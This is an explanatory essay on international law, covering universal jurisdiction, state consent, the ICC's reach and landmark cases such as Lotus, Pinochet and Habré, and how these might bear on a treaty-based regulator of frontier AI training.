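# Universal jurisdiction for an international AI regulator: what it would mean, how its tasks could be divided, and how its decisions could be enforced

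## Background: jurisdiction, state consent and AI that crosses borders

Universal jurisdiction for an international AI regulator is the idea that a body created by states should have authority over AI development wherever it happens. It responds to the practical question of who may stop a company in one country from training a dangerous AI model that people everywhere can use. The company's own government clearly may, if it chooses to. Whether anyone else may depends on long-standing rules about state authority. These rules give states wide freedom to pass laws that concern foreigners, but strictly limit their power to send officials abroad to enforce those laws.

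Lawyers already use "universal jurisdiction" in a narrower sense, to mean the authority of any state to try certain grave crimes even if it has no link to the offender, the victim or the place where the crime took place. This is an exception to the ordinary rules of jurisdiction, and understanding it requires knowing those rules.

### What there is to regulate

An AI model is a very large set of numbers called weights. During training, computers process enormous amounts of text, images or practice tasks and gradually adjust the weights to improve the model's outputs. "Frontier AI" means the most capable general-purpose models at any given time. Training one takes thousands of specialised chips running for weeks or months in data centres, which house the chips and supply them with power and cooling.

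Engineers measure this work in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. Ten thousand chips that each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, running continuously for 100 days, perform about 8.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A compute threshold is a number of FLOP above which a law or treaty requires developers to report training, restricts it or bans it. Regulators like this measure because they can apply it before anyone knows what the finished model can do. But it is a crude proxy for a model's ability, because better training methods achieve the same ability with less computation.

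A large data centre is hard to hide and sits within some state's territory. The model weights it produces are a file that someone can copy to another continent in hours, and anyone with a copy and enough hardware can run the model. A government therefore has its best chance of stopping a dangerous model before training ends, and the government whose territory contains the data centre is best placed to do it.

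### Making rules, judging cases, compelling obedience

*Extraterritoriality* (Kamminga, 2020) divides jurisdiction into three parts. Prescriptive jurisdiction is the authority to lay down legal norms, such as a parliament's ban on unlicensed training above a compute threshold. Adjudicative jurisdiction is the authority to decide competing claims, as when a court hears the case against a company that trained without a licence. Enforcement jurisdiction is the authority to secure compliance, for example by sending police to the data centre to switch off the machines.

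In *International jurisdiction law*, Ryngaert counts seizing evidence and inspecting facilities as enforcement, alongside arrest. Inspecting a foreign data centre therefore requires permission, just as closing it does.

The parts also depend on one another. According to a 2006 outline by the International Law Commission, the UN's expert body for developing and codifying international law, a state that had no right to make a rule has no right to judge or punish anyone under it. Adjudicative jurisdiction is the least distinct of the three. As Ryngaert explains, the category is useful mainly in civil cases, where a court may apply another country's law. In criminal cases courts apply their own state's law, so the right to judge largely follows the right to legislate.

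### The Lotus case

The leading case on how far these powers extend arose from a collision on the high seas on 2 August 1926, when the French mail steamer *Lotus* struck a Turkish coal ship, the *Boz-Kourt*. The *Boz-Kourt* sank and eight Turkish nationals died. When the *Lotus* reached Constantinople, Turkish police arrested its officer of the watch, Lieutenant Demons, and a criminal court sentenced him to eighty days in prison and a fine of twenty-two pounds. France protested that only French courts could try him. The two governments agreed to put the question to the Permanent Court of International Justice, the predecessor of the International Court of Justice.

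France argued that Turkey needed a rule of international law allowing the prosecution, while Turkey argued that it could prosecute unless a rule forbade it. The Court sided with Turkey in 1927, on the casting vote of its President. It held that a state may not exercise its power "in any form in the territory of another State" unless custom or a treaty permits it, but that international law leaves a state "a wide measure of discretion" when it acts at home on events that happened abroad. Turkey had acted at home, applying Turkish law to a collision at sea and arresting Demons after he came ashore in a Turkish port.

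On the Court's reasoning in *Lotus*, a state may make it a crime for an AI company to recklessly train a dangerous model, even when the training happens abroad. The state may arrest the company's chief executive at an airport in its territory, but it may not send police to the foreign data centre.

The permissive half of this ruling now needs a qualification. Kamminga points out that state practice does not support the view that states may legislate about anything abroad unless a rule forbids it; they need a sufficient connection to it. Ryngaert likewise finds practice closer to a 1935 Harvard draft, under which a state needs a recognised ground, and the International Law Commission also required at least one. Yet *Extraterritoriality's Empire* (2024) reports that few international lawyers dispute states' broad authority to extend their laws abroad. The two positions are closer than they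 sound, because states legislate widely about foreign conduct but nearly always cite a link when they do.

### The ordinary grounds

Suppose a company incorporated in Country A rents a data centre in Country B, trains a model there and sells access online. Someone then uses the model to do serious damage in Country C, where the injured include citizens of Country D. Each country has a different claim to jurisdiction.

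| Ground | Link between the state and the conduct | AI example |
|---|---|---|
| Territory | The conduct happens there, at least in part | Country B limits what the data centre on its soil may train |
| Nationality | The person or company belongs to the state | Country A forbids its companies to train such models anywhere |
| Nationality of the victim | The conduct injures the state's citizens | Country D prosecutes the developer for the harm to its citizens |
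| Protection of the state | The conduct threatens the state's security or basic functions | Country C makes it a crime to build, anywhere, a model for breaking into its government's networks |
| Effects | Conduct abroad has substantial consequences at home | Country C fines the company for the damage to its economy |

Territory is the least contested basis for jurisdiction, but states interpret it broadly. Ryngaert describes American cases in which the territorial link was an email that passed through a US server or a dollar payment that cleared through a US bank. He finds such links troubling because people cannot foresee whose law will apply to them. Such links would be very easy to find for AI services, since a single question to a model may pass through several countries on its way to a data centre.

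Governments that control access to large markets can use territory in a sturdier way, by setting conditions for entry. The European Union requires foreign technology companies to follow its data protection rules if they want access to its market, which has in effect set a worldwide standard. A state could similarly refuse entry to any AI model whose developer had skipped certain safety tests, wherever the model was trained. Ryngaert notes that such measures have drawn less protest than one might expect, but that they can also amount to rich countries imposing their preferences on poorer ones.

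Nationality is nearly as secure a basis for jurisdiction, and it covers companies as well as people. It is harder to apply to foreign subsidiaries. The United States has applied its sanctions rules to foreign firms under American control, over European objections, and Country A would face the same objection if its company trained the model through a subsidiary incorporated in Country B.

The nationality of the victim is the most controversial of the five grounds. States accept it mainly for terrorism and other serious crimes and hardly use it outside criminal law, so it would be a poor basis for a licensing system. Nobody disputes the protective ground in principle, but international law does little to limit what a state may call a threat. Ryngaert's example is the 2020 national security law for Hong Kong, which extends to offences that non-residents commit outside the territory. A government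 that regarded a rival's frontier model as a danger to its security would be tempted to claim jurisdiction on this ground.

Effects seem the natural ground for jurisdiction over AI, because the harm may occur far from where a model was trained. The doctrine grew out of American competition law. Kamminga cites a 1945 judgment in a case against the Aluminum Company of America, in which a US court held that a state may impose liability for conduct abroad that has consequences within its borders. The European Union has since relied on the same principle against American technology companies. But states have never agreed on the doctrine's exact contents. It also leaves a gap for AI, because a regulator most wants to prevent harm that has not happened yet, and on a strict reading a dangerous model sitting unused on a server has had no effects anywhere.

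No ground for jurisdiction formally outranks another, so Countries A, B and C may all have valid claims and may give the company contradictory orders. States also meet resistance when they apply their laws too broadly abroad. In 1982 the United States tried to stop non-American firms from exporting oil and gas equipment to the Soviet Union. Its allies objected, and it eventually suspended enforcement.

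### Acting on another state's territory

There is no comparable list of grounds for enforcement abroad, which requires the consent of the state where it takes place. In 1960 Israeli agents seized Adolf Eichmann, one of the organisers of the Holocaust, in Argentina and took him to Israel for trial. The UN Security Council asked Israel to make appropriate reparation to Argentina. If the rule applied even to the capture of Eichmann, it would be hard to argue that it does not apply to enforcement against a suspicious data centre. States sometimes break the rule, and the abduction did not prevent Eichmann's trial, but other governments treat such operations as violations.

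The law is less settled on data, which is much of what an AI regulator would want to see. Ryngaert thinks that police who hack into computers in another country probably violate the ban. It remains unclear whether a state may lawfully order a company to hand over data that it controls but stores abroad. Western states increasingly issue such orders or plan to, but the practice is far from universal. Country A might therefore obtain the training records by ordering its own company to hand them over, while Country C probably could not lawfully hack into the server in Country B to get them.

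A state can consent to another state exercising jurisdiction that it would otherwise lack. After flight MH17 was destroyed over Ukraine in 2014, Ukraine agreed to give the Netherlands jurisdiction over the killing of passengers who were not Dutch. States also sign agreements that let foreign patrols board ships under their flag to search for drugs or smuggled migrants. An international AI regulator would need this kind of consent from many states at once.

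### Organisations that hold only what states give them

A state has general authority over its territory simply because it is a state, but an international organisation has no such general authority. For example, the assembly of the World Health Organization (WHO) asked the International Court of Justice, the UN's principal court, whether using nuclear weapons would be lawful, given their effects on health and the environment. The Court declined to answer (International Court of Justice, 1996). It reasoned that the WHO could deal with the medical effects of nuclear weapons, but that none of the functions in its constitution concerned their legality, and that the effects on health would be the same whether or not their use was legal.

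The Court explained that international organisations "do not, unlike States, possess a general competence". Under the principle of speciality, their founding states give them powers for particular purposes. Organisations may also have implied powers, which the founding text does not mention but which they need to do their work. The Court declined to extend implied powers to cover the WHO's question, and it added that a properly conducted majority vote cannot give an organisation authority it lacks.

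If a treaty set up an AI body to study risks and publish reports, a majority vote of its members during an emergency would not give it the power to halt a training run. If the body's task were to verify compliance with a compute threshold, a court might well imply a power to ask for records of chip use. Drafters who want the body to be able to close data centres should write that power into the treaty. No existing global AI body can compel a state or a company to do anything.

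How broad a mandate states should give a regulator is a separate dispute. *A Problem-Solving Approach to International AI Governance* (2026) questions whether treaties could or should regulate something as widespread as AI, and argues for narrower regimes on discrete problems, such as autonomous weapons. The speciality principle gives this view some support, because the limits of a body's powers are much easier to define if it supervises very large training runs than if it supervises "AI".

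### States outside the treaty

The powers that members give a regulator also apply only to those members. Under the 1969 *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, a treaty binds its parties (Article 26) and creates no duties or rights for any other state without that state's consent (Article 34). An outside state must accept a duty expressly and in writing. Members cannot obtain this consent by force, because a treaty is void if a state joined under an unlawful military threat. Under Article 38, a treaty rule can still come to bind outside states as customary international law, the unwritten law that develops from what states generally do and accept as obligatory.

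Suppose a hundred states create a regulator and ban training above a certain threshold, but Country B stays out. The company from Country A trains its model there anyway. Country B has broken no promise, and neither the regulator nor its members, however many there are, can lawfully send inspectors to the site without permission from Country B or authorisation from the UN Security Council. The members still have the powers they held before the treaty. Country A can forbid its own company to train in Country B, Country C can keep the model off its market, and the treaty can commit members to use such powers together.

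## What universal jurisdiction is in international law

The powers that members keep against an outside state all depend on a link, such as the nationality of the company or access to the members' own market. Universal jurisdiction is the power to prosecute without any such link. *The AU-EU Expert Report on the Principle of Universal Jurisdiction* (Council of the European Union, 2009) gives the most careful definition. Six independent experts wrote it after African governments complained about European prosecutions. They define universal jurisdiction as a state's prosecution of a crime that a foreigner committed abroad against other foreigners, and that did not directly threaten the state's own vital interests. The links must be missing when the crime takes place, so the case still counts as universal jurisdiction if the suspect later settles in the prosecuting state.

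Jalloh (2018), in *A Proposal for the International Law Commission to Study Universal Criminal Jurisdiction*, describes universal jurisdiction as criminal jurisdiction "based solely on the nature of the crime", but warns that no single definition is accepted worldwide. It is a power that states hold over individuals accused of crimes. It widens a state's authority to make rules and judge cases, but does not lift the ban on enforcement abroad. A state may therefore try a foreign torturer whom its police arrest at home, but may not send officers abroad to arrest him.

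### What it is easily confused with

Governments have trouble defining the limits of universal jurisdiction. The subject has been on the UN General Assembly's agenda since 2009, when Tanzania, on behalf of the African states, asked for a debate. According to the United Nations' *The scope and application of the principle of universal jurisdiction*, the Assembly invited a working group at its 2026 session to consider how the principle differs from "other related concepts".

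Universal jurisdiction is the form of extraterritorial jurisdiction that requires no link between the country exercising it and the crime, the accused or the victim at the time of the crime. Suppose an army officer tortures a prisoner in Country A and later moves to Country B. If neither he nor the victim had any connection to Country B when the crime happened, Country B exercises universal jurisdiction by trying him. If the victim was a citizen of Country B, the trial is still extraterritorial because the crime happened abroad, but the jurisdiction is based on the victim's nationality.

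A treaty may also oblige Country B either to prosecute the officer or to hand him to a state that will. Lawyers call this duty *aut dedere aut judicare* ("extradite or prosecute"). The AU-EU experts treat it as separate from universal jurisdiction, since the question of whether Country B must use its authority to try such a case arises only once it has given its courts that authority. The duty can also apply under ordinary jurisdiction, for example if the officer was a citizen of Country B all along.

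An international court might try him instead. Its authority would come from the states that created it or from the UN Security Council, as with the International Criminal Court (ICC) in The Hague. *Universal Jurisdiction*, published by the Federal Judicial Center, the research agency of the US federal courts, uses the term more loosely, applying it to international tribunals such as the Special Court for Sierra Leone. But that court existed because Sierra Leone had agreed to it with the UN, so it is better evidence of what consent can achieve than of universal jurisdiction.

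Finally, Country C might take Country A itself to court. In the 1970 *Barcelona Traction* case, the International Court of Justice recognised that states owe some duties to the international community as a whole, so every state has a legal interest in seeing them observed. Such a case is about a state's responsibility and cannot lead to a prison sentence. In 2019 The Gambia sued Myanmar over atrocities against the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority. The Federal Judicial Center lists this case too as universal jurisdiction, but the defendant is a state, and the court's authority comes from a treaty that both countries joined.

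### Which crimes, and why

Piracy is the oldest of the accepted crimes. Universal jurisdiction covers it largely because pirates attack ships on the high seas, which are no state's territory, and would often escape if only their own government or that of the ship they attacked could act. Piracy is also the only one of the accepted crimes for which any state may go out and arrest suspects, because a warship that seizes pirates on the high seas does not enter another state's territory.

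The remaining crimes usually happen on land, in countries that have police and courts. The case for universal jurisdiction over them depends on how grave they are and how likely the home state is to do nothing. Jalloh, drawing on work by the International Law Commission in 1996, notes that the state that ordinarily has the right to prosecute may have tolerated or even encouraged the crimes. Supporters also argue that crimes on this scale endanger the peace and security of every state.

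Grave breaches of the 1949 Geneva Conventions are the most serious war crimes, such as the wilful killing of prisoners of war or of civilians in enemy hands. Governments at war are reluctant to try their own soldiers, and few people would trust the enemy to try them fairly, so the conventions also place duties on every other party. In its 2025 statement *UN General Assembly 80th session*, the International Committee of the Red Cross reminded governments that parties must actively search for suspects.

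The 1984 Convention against Torture defines torture as involving a public official, so the government that would normally prosecute is the one whose official is under suspicion. The convention tries to deny torturers refuge abroad. Genocide and crimes against humanity raise the same difficulty on a larger scale. Genocide means acts intended to destroy a national, ethnic, racial or religious group, and crimes against humanity include murder or enslavement in a widespread or systematic attack on civilians. Governments and armed groups that control territory commit most of these crimes, and they seldom prosecute themselves while they hold power.

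According to the AU-EU experts, states generally accept that customary international law permits universal jurisdiction over all these crimes. But it doesn't require states to exercise it, so under custom alone a government could ignore a genocide suspect living openly in its capital. Duties to act come from treaties, which differ from crime to crime.

| Crime | Does custom permit universal jurisdiction? | What treaties require |
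|---|---|---|
| Piracy | Yes | Cooperation against piracy, but no general duty to prosecute |
| Grave breaches of the Geneva Conventions | Yes, as war crimes | Parties must search for suspects and try them or hand them over |
| Torture | Yes | Parties must extradite suspects found on their territory or submit the case for prosecution |
| Genocide | Yes | Trial where the crime took place or before an international court |
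| Crimes against humanity | Yes, though some states object | No general treaty yet; negotiations are under way |

No AI offence is on the list. Universal jurisdiction over genocide has to rest on custom, because Article VI of the 1948 Genocide Convention mentions only the courts of the state where the genocide happened and an international tribunal, though Jalloh cites the convention among the treaties that require states to prosecute without a link.

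Many other treaties, such as those on hijacking, hostage-taking and terrorist bombing, oblige their parties to prosecute or extradite suspects found on their territory. It is disputed whether these treaties create universal jurisdiction. *Treaty Obligations to Extradite or Prosecute & "Universal Jurisdiction"* (2018) argues that they do not, and uses the term "treaty-based jurisdiction" instead. On that view, the parties have only permitted one another to try certain cases. This matters most for countries outside the treaty, because they have given no such permission and their citizens would be covered only if the right to try these cases also existed in customary law.

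A US appeals court made this distinction in 2003 in the case of Ramzi Yousef, who had planted a bomb on a Philippine airliner flying to Japan. The court held that customary international law did not allow universal jurisdiction over terrorism, partly because states could not agree on what terrorism is. But it upheld the conviction, relying on the threat to American security and a treaty against attacks on aircraft.

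### Eichmann and Pinochet

Adolf Eichmann's trial in Jerusalem in 1961 is the most famous use of universal jurisdiction. His lawyers argued that he had acted in Europe before Israel existed, and that Israeli agents had kidnapped him to bring him to court. They also pointed to Article VI of the Genocide Convention, which gave Israel no role. The Israeli courts answered that the convention did not remove the right to try him under customary law. In 1962 the Supreme Court compared Eichmann's crimes to piracy, as offences against the whole international community that any state may punish on its behalf. The judges also accepted a second basis for jurisdiction, Israel's special connection with the Jewish victims.

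The courts held that the kidnapping wronged Argentina but gave Eichmann no defence. The two governments had already settled the matter by then. Jalloh recounts that Israel expressed regret, Argentina found this insufficient and expelled the Israeli ambassador, and a joint statement later declared the incident closed. Courts in some other countries have since refused to try defendants abducted by their own country's authorities.

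British police arrested Augusto Pinochet, Chile's military ruler from 1973 to 1990, in London in October 1998 at the request of a Spanish judge. Spanish law at the time allowed universal jurisdiction over several grave crimes, and some of the victims were Spanish. Pinochet claimed immunity as a former head of state. In March 1999 the House of Lords, then the highest British court, ruled that he had none for torture committed after Chile, Spain and Britain had all joined the Convention against Torture. The convention defines torture as a crime of officials, so it would have achieved little if every official could claim immunity for acting in an official role.

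The same judgment removed most of the charges. Britain could extradite Pinochet only for conduct that was a crime under British law when it took place, and Britain had made torture abroad a crime only in September 1988, near the end of his rule. The British government released him in March 2000 because of ill health, and he flew home without a trial in Spain. Even so, after the ruling other former leaders could no longer assume that they were safe to travel.

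### Belgium's law and the immunity of ministers

Belgium claimed broader universal jurisdiction than almost any other country. A 1993 law gave its courts universal jurisdiction over grave breaches of the Geneva Conventions, and in 1999 parliament added genocide and crimes against humanity and ruled out official position as a defence. Victims could start an investigation themselves, even if the suspect had never been to Belgium. In 2001 a Brussels jury convicted four Rwandans for their part in the 1994 genocide, and the court sentenced them to between 12 and 20 years in prison. All four had been living in Belgium, and their trial caused little diplomatic trouble.

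Cases against people in power went differently. On 11 April 2000 a Belgian judge issued an arrest warrant for Abdoulaye Yerodia, the foreign minister of the Democratic Republic of the Congo, over speeches that allegedly incited massacres of Tutsi people. Congo took Belgium to the International Court of Justice. In 2002 the Court held, by thirteen votes to three, that a serving foreign minister has complete immunity from criminal proceedings in other countries' courts, even for war crimes and crimes against humanity. The Court reasoned that ministers must be able to travel and negotiate, and that the mere risk of arrest could deter them. It ordered Belgium to cancel the warrant.

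The Court denied that this amounted to impunity. A minister's own country can prosecute him or waive his immunity, and some international courts can try him. After he leaves office, foreign courts can try him for acts before or after his term, and for private acts during it. The Court did not decide how far official acts, such as ordering a massacre, remain protected after that. The House of Lords had already answered that question for torture.

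The Court also did not decide whether Belgium had been entitled to use universal jurisdiction, because Congo had dropped that argument. Several judges addressed the question in their own opinions and disagreed sharply. President Guillaume thought that customary law recognised true universal jurisdiction only over piracy. Judges Higgins, Kooijmans and Buergenthal found no rule against it for the gravest crimes, provided that states respected immunity and other safeguards. The Court has never ruled on whether universal jurisdiction under customary law covers atrocities, although most governments accept that it does.

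Meanwhile complaints in Belgium multiplied, including some against Israel's prime minister Ariel Sharon and Palestinian leader Yasser Arafat. In 2003 Iraqis filed a case over the 1991 Gulf War against former US president George H. W. Bush, Dick Cheney and Colin Powell. US defence secretary Donald Rumsfeld threatened to withhold money for NATO's new headquarters in Brussels. Within months the Belgian parliament replaced the law with one that generally requires the suspect or the victim to be Belgian or live in Belgium, unless a treaty or customary international law obliges Belgium to prosecute.

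Spain's parliament also narrowed the country's law after Spanish courts pursued former Chinese leaders in 2013 over alleged genocide in Tibet and China threatened relations between the two countries. According to the Federal Judicial Center, Spanish courts can now act only if no other competent court is already doing so and the case involves Spanish victims, Spanish interests or a suspect in Spain.

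### Habré and the duty to prosecute

Hissène Habré's security police carried out mass killing and torture while he ruled Chad from 1982 to 1990. He then fled to Senegal. When victims brought a case there in 2000, the Senegalese courts decided that they could not hear it, because Senegal had joined the Convention against Torture but its parliament had never passed a law giving the courts jurisdiction over torture committed abroad. The AU-EU experts found in 2009 that most African parties to the convention had not passed such a law.

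Belgium had opened its own investigation and asked for Habré's extradition in 2005. Senegal delayed for years, so Belgium went to the International Court of Justice, which ruled in 2012 that Senegal had broken the convention and must prosecute him without further delay if it did not extradite him. The Court rejected Senegal's argument that it lacked the money for a trial. It also held that Belgium did not need to show that it had been injured itself, because each party to the convention owes these duties to all the others.

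Schuetze and Wetzel (2026), in *Symposium on Prosecuting Asia-Pacific Crimes*, also conclude from the case that prosecution is an obligation and extradition only an option. A state that holds a suspect therefore need not wait for an extradition request before prosecuting him. Senegal set up a special court with the African Union, which convicted Habré of war crimes, torture and crimes against humanity in 2016 and sentenced him to life in prison. By then he had lived in Senegal for more than 25 years. The treaty duty did more to bring about this trial than Belgium's ambitious law, but it worked only because Senegal had accepted both the duty and the Court's authority to rule on it.

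### Recent cases and practical limits

More than three quarters of UN member states allow their courts to use universal jurisdiction over at least one of the main atrocity crimes, according to the Federal Judicial Center. Far fewer states use it in practice. The *Universal Jurisdiction Annual Review* (2026), which TRIAL International publishes with other human rights organisations, covers 86 cases, 34 of them new, in 20 countries during 2025, and records 23 convictions.

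Most of the figures fell, although TRIAL International describes them as rising every year. FIDH's *Universal jurisdiction annual review* (2025), the previous edition of the same survey, lists 95 cases, 36 of them new, and 27 convictions for 2024. Only the number of countries grew, from 16. The counts also overstate the use of universal jurisdiction, because TRIAL International includes cases in which the suspect or victim was a citizen of the prosecuting state.

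Successful cases tend to involve a suspect who has left office and is within reach of the prosecuting country's police. Ousman Sonko, a former interior minister of The Gambia, fled to Switzerland after losing his office and applied for asylum. Swiss police arrested him there in January 2017, after TRIAL International filed a complaint. In May 2024 the Swiss Federal Criminal Court convicted him of crimes against humanity and sentenced him to 20 years in prison.

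The first practical limit is whether the suspect is in the country. Many countries require this before they will open a case, and others will not hold a trial without the defendant. Argentina is more permissive. In February 2025, one of its courts issued warrants for Myanmar's military leader, Min Aung Hlaing, and other officials over the treatment of the Rohingya. The warrants make travel riskier for these officials, but Argentine police cannot arrest them in Myanmar, and immunity may protect serving leaders in other countries.

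Evidence is harder to obtain when the government concerned refuses to let foreign investigators in. Ukraine has been willing to help. The Brussels Times' *European courts expand reach with universal jurisdiction over war crimes, genocide* (2026) describes a joint team through which prosecutors from several countries work on crimes committed in Ukraine, and reports that Finland has convicted a Russian national of war crimes committed there in 2014. Elsewhere, investigators often have to build cases from refugees' testimony and material smuggled out of the country. This work requires specialised police and prosecutors, whom many countries cannot afford.

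Prosecuting a refugee who once ran a prison carries far less political risk for a government than prosecuting an ally's defence minister, and the Federal Judicial Center notes a trend towards lower-level suspects already present in the country. Jalloh reports that African, Latin American and non-aligned states complain that only nationals of weaker countries have been real targets. The African Union affirms the principle of universal jurisdiction but objects to its selective and political use against African officials. It has called for a moratorium on warrants and for an international body to review how states use universal jurisdiction. European governments reply that they act where the home state will not. Both claims can be true, since a court may have good grounds for every case it takes and still avoid cases that would anger a major power.

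### The crimes against humanity convention in 2026

States are negotiating a treaty that would turn the customary permission to exercise universal jurisdiction over crimes against humanity into a duty. The negotiations start from draft articles that the International Law Commission completed in 2019. Draft Article 7 requires each party to establish jurisdiction over these crimes when they are committed on its territory or by its nationals, and also when a suspect is present on its territory and it does not hand the suspect over. Schuetze and Wetzel call this last basis conditional universal jurisdiction, since the suspect's presence is the only condition.

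Once someone recognises a suspect, the articles require the state to take the suspect into custody if the evidence warrants it (Article 9). The state must also immediately notify other states that may have jurisdiction, which can request extradition. It must give due consideration to a request from the state where the crimes took place (Article 13), but it need not agree. If it does not extradite the suspect or surrender him to an international tribunal, it must submit the case to its own prosecutors (Article 10).

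About 65 states and the European Union proposed amendments by the April 2026 deadline. China wants to delete the rule on suspects who are merely present, which would leave jurisdiction based on territory or nationality. Singapore and Türkiye would limit the rule to nationals of states that join the convention, in Singapore's case because it treats the rule as treaty-based jurisdiction. Türkiye would also give priority to the state where the crime happened or the accused's state of nationality, and Iran wants "due regard" for the most closely connected state. South Korea broadly supports the existing text.

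Schuetze and Wetzel, who both work for Amnesty International, argue that a priority rule would let a suspect's home government delay or block a trial by claiming that it intends to hold one itself. The risk is real, because that government's own officials may be the suspects. But there is also a practical reason for a priority rule, since witnesses and evidence are usually in the country where the crimes took place. A priority that lapsed unless that country opened a genuine case would partly answer the objection, though someone would have to judge whether the case was genuine.

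Immunity is also in dispute. Just Security's *The Crimes Against Humanity Treaty Advances with First Preparatory Committee* (2026) reports that Russia proposed affirming the immunity of state officials at the first preparatory session in January. Depending on its wording, such a clause could shield former officials as well as serving ones, and so block many of the prosecutions that the Pinochet ruling made possible. Most delegations welcomed the draft, but Russia and a few others also fought over procedure, and delegates spent days settling who would sit on the organising bureau.

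More than 80 states spoke when the General Assembly's legal committee returned to the subject on 12 and 13 October, according to *In Ergänzung zu Rom* (Wetzel, 2026). India stressed that states have the primary responsibility to prosecute through their own courts, and asked that the framework cover sufficiently grave terrorist acts, according to *India calls for terrorist acts meeting threshold to be recognised as crimes* (webindia123, 2026). The United Nations has scheduled a second preparatory session for 12 to 15 April 2027 and a treaty conference for three weeks in each of 2028 and 2029. The 2027 session is due to consider the conference's voting rules. Singapore has urged states to adopt the results by consensus, which would let a handful of opponents delay the rule on suspects who are merely present, however many governments support it.

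## Four meanings of universal jurisdiction for an AI regulator

In its established sense, universal jurisdiction belongs to states, not to international bodies. Someone who wants an AI regulator to have it may mean one of four things. The first is that any state could prosecute people for an AI crime, wherever they committed it. The second is that nearly every state would join the regulator's treaty, which would make its reach worldwide by consent. The third is that the regulator would have authority over AI development everywhere, including in states that refused to join. The fourth is that its rules would reach companies everywhere in practice, because the companies need customers or chips from member states.

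One case, involving different countries from the earlier example, shows how far these ideas differ. A company from Country C rents a data centre in Country A and trains a model there that is larger than the regulator's treaty allows. It stores the weights on a server in Country B and sells access online. Someone uses the model to disable a hospital network in Country D, and patients die. B, C and D have joined the treaty, but A has not.

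### Any state may prosecute

Of these ideas, only prosecution by any state matches the established legal meaning. It would require a new rule of customary law, or a treaty among the states that accepted it. Each state would also need a law giving its courts this power, which Senegal lacked when victims first brought their case against Habré. A customary rule would bind individuals everywhere, but states have not agreed on any AI crime, and the regulator would have little part in enforcing one. Langer (2015), in *The Archipelago and the Wheel*, compares universal jurisdiction to an archipelago of national police forces and courts with no centre. A regulator could send evidence to national prosecutors, but it could not decide whom they put on trial.

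Existing international crimes cover some harm that people do with AI. Wilmshurst, Moynihan and van Benthem (2026), in *Securing justice for cyber-enabled international crimes*, explain that international criminal law applies whatever tool the offender uses. Their example is someone who hacks into a nuclear power station to kill thousands of people. In December 2025 the ICC prosecutor's office issued a policy on such cases. According to the American Society of International Law (ASIL), the policy applies the Court's existing crimes fully to conduct in cyberspace.

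Whoever attacked the hospitals in D might therefore face an international charge, if the attack formed part of a war or of a wider campaign against civilians. The company would not, because only natural persons can commit crimes under the Rome Statute, the treaty that created the ICC. Wilmshurst and colleagues note that this excludes corporations and AI systems. The company's developers could be liable if they used AI as a tool for such a crime, but training too large a model is not an international crime.

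### Nearly every state joins

A treaty with near-universal membership would need no exception to the ordinary rules of jurisdiction, because each member would consent to the regulator's powers over its own territory and companies. The treaty would bind states, which would pass laws to bind companies. Völkerrechtsblog's *Should AI Be Organized?* (2026) argues for such a body, a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization with authority to harmonise safety standards and monitor compliance. The argument builds on a proposal China made in July 2025.

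There is no treaty that is both strict and widely adopted. The International Civil Aviation Organization achieved near-universal adoption of its standards, but Article 38 of its founding convention lets a state depart from them if it reports the difference. Under a similar clause, a state could tell the AI regulator that it did not follow the limit on training and still remain a member in good standing. Even the Genocide Convention had only 153 parties in 2023, which left about forty UN members outside it, according to *The Conferred Jurisdiction of the International Criminal Court* (Sadat, 2023).

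Völkerrechtsblog suggests starting with a general convention and adding protocols as states become willing to accept more. This would probably attract more members, but a government could sign the convention and stay out of the protocol that limited training. The proposal also leaves military AI to separate treaties. The regulator could therefore have every state as a member and still have no authority over the training runs that governments cared about most.

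### How the International Criminal Court reaches non-members

A regulator with authority over states that refused to join would need a stronger legal basis than other states' consent. The ICC is the nearest working precedent, because it tries people whose governments never accepted it. Under Article 12 of the Rome Statute, the Court may act if the conduct took place in a member state or on a ship or aircraft registered in one, or if the accused is a national of one. In 2019 it convicted Bosco Ntaganda, who came from Rwanda, a non-member, of crimes in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, a member.

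The United States argued during the 1998 negotiations that this breaks the rule that a treaty cannot bind a state without its consent. Philippe Kirsch, the Canadian diplomat who chaired the conference, replied that the Statute places no duty on outside states and confirms that people are subject to the law of the places they travel to, including law that comes from treaties. Most states and scholars accepted this answer. Sadat reports that David Scheffer, who had made the argument for the United States, wrote in 2020 that the argument had very little credibility.

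AI development would often be spread across members and non-members, and the Court has already had to decide whether it has jurisdiction over a crime that crosses the border between the two. In 2017 violence in Myanmar, a non-member, drove at least 700,000 Rohingya into Bangladesh, a member. The attackers never left Myanmar, but deportation requires victims to cross a border, so part of the crime took place in Bangladesh. The ICC (2018) ruled by a majority that it could exercise jurisdiction over the alleged deportation, and in November 2019 another panel of its judges authorised an investigation.

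The ICC (2019) surveyed national laws and found five ways in which states connect a cross-border crime to their territory:

- the crime begins abroad and ends at home;
- the crime begins at home and ends abroad;
- some part of it happens at home, whether or not that part belongs to the legal definition of the offence;
- at least one element of the legal definition happens at home;
- the crime happens abroad but has effects at home.

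The members had not told the Court to use a narrower test, so the judges presumed that the members had given it all the territorial jurisdiction that customary law allows. The judges still required at least part of the criminal conduct to take place in a member state. The refugees' crossing met that requirement, so the judges did not need to rely on effects.

Whether part of the offence takes place in D depends on how the drafters of an AI treaty define it. The judges observed that in a killing, the victim's death is part of what the prosecutor must prove. If the treaty prohibited causing deaths through reckless training, the deaths in the hospitals would place part of the offence in D. If it prohibited training without a licence, the company would have completed the offence in A before anyone in D was hurt, and D could rely only on the effects in its territory.

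The Security Council can refer a situation anywhere in the world to the Court, and Article 12 then does not apply. Galand (2015) gives two possible explanations of this power. Either the crimes are subject to universal jurisdiction because of their nature, or the Council is using its powers under the UN Charter. Langer takes the second view. As long as no AI offence is subject to universal jurisdiction, an AI regulator could rely only on the Charter explanation. Under that explanation, Country A would in a sense have consented when it joined the UN.

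Even after a referral, the Court has no police force. After the Council referred the conflict in Darfur, the Court charged Sudan's president, Omar al-Bashir, although Sudan was not a member. In 2017 he attended a summit in Jordan, which was a member, but Jordan refused to arrest him. Two years later the Court's appeal judges ruled that Jordan should have arrested him.

### Can states give a regulator what they lack?

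The usual explanation of the ICC's power over non-members' citizens is delegated jurisdiction, meaning that the Court holds powers its members passed to it. *JUSTICE*, a legal periodical, reports that most scholars take this view. The argument runs as follows:

1. A state may apply its criminal law to anyone who commits a crime on its territory, including foreigners, without asking their governments.
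2. States may do together what each of them could do alone. The judges at Nuremberg relied on this idea when they defended the Allies' right to try Nazi leaders.
3. A state may therefore pass its power over such crimes to a court that it sets up with others.
4. The court may then try a foreigner for a crime on a member's territory, and it needs no more permission from the foreigner's government than the member did.

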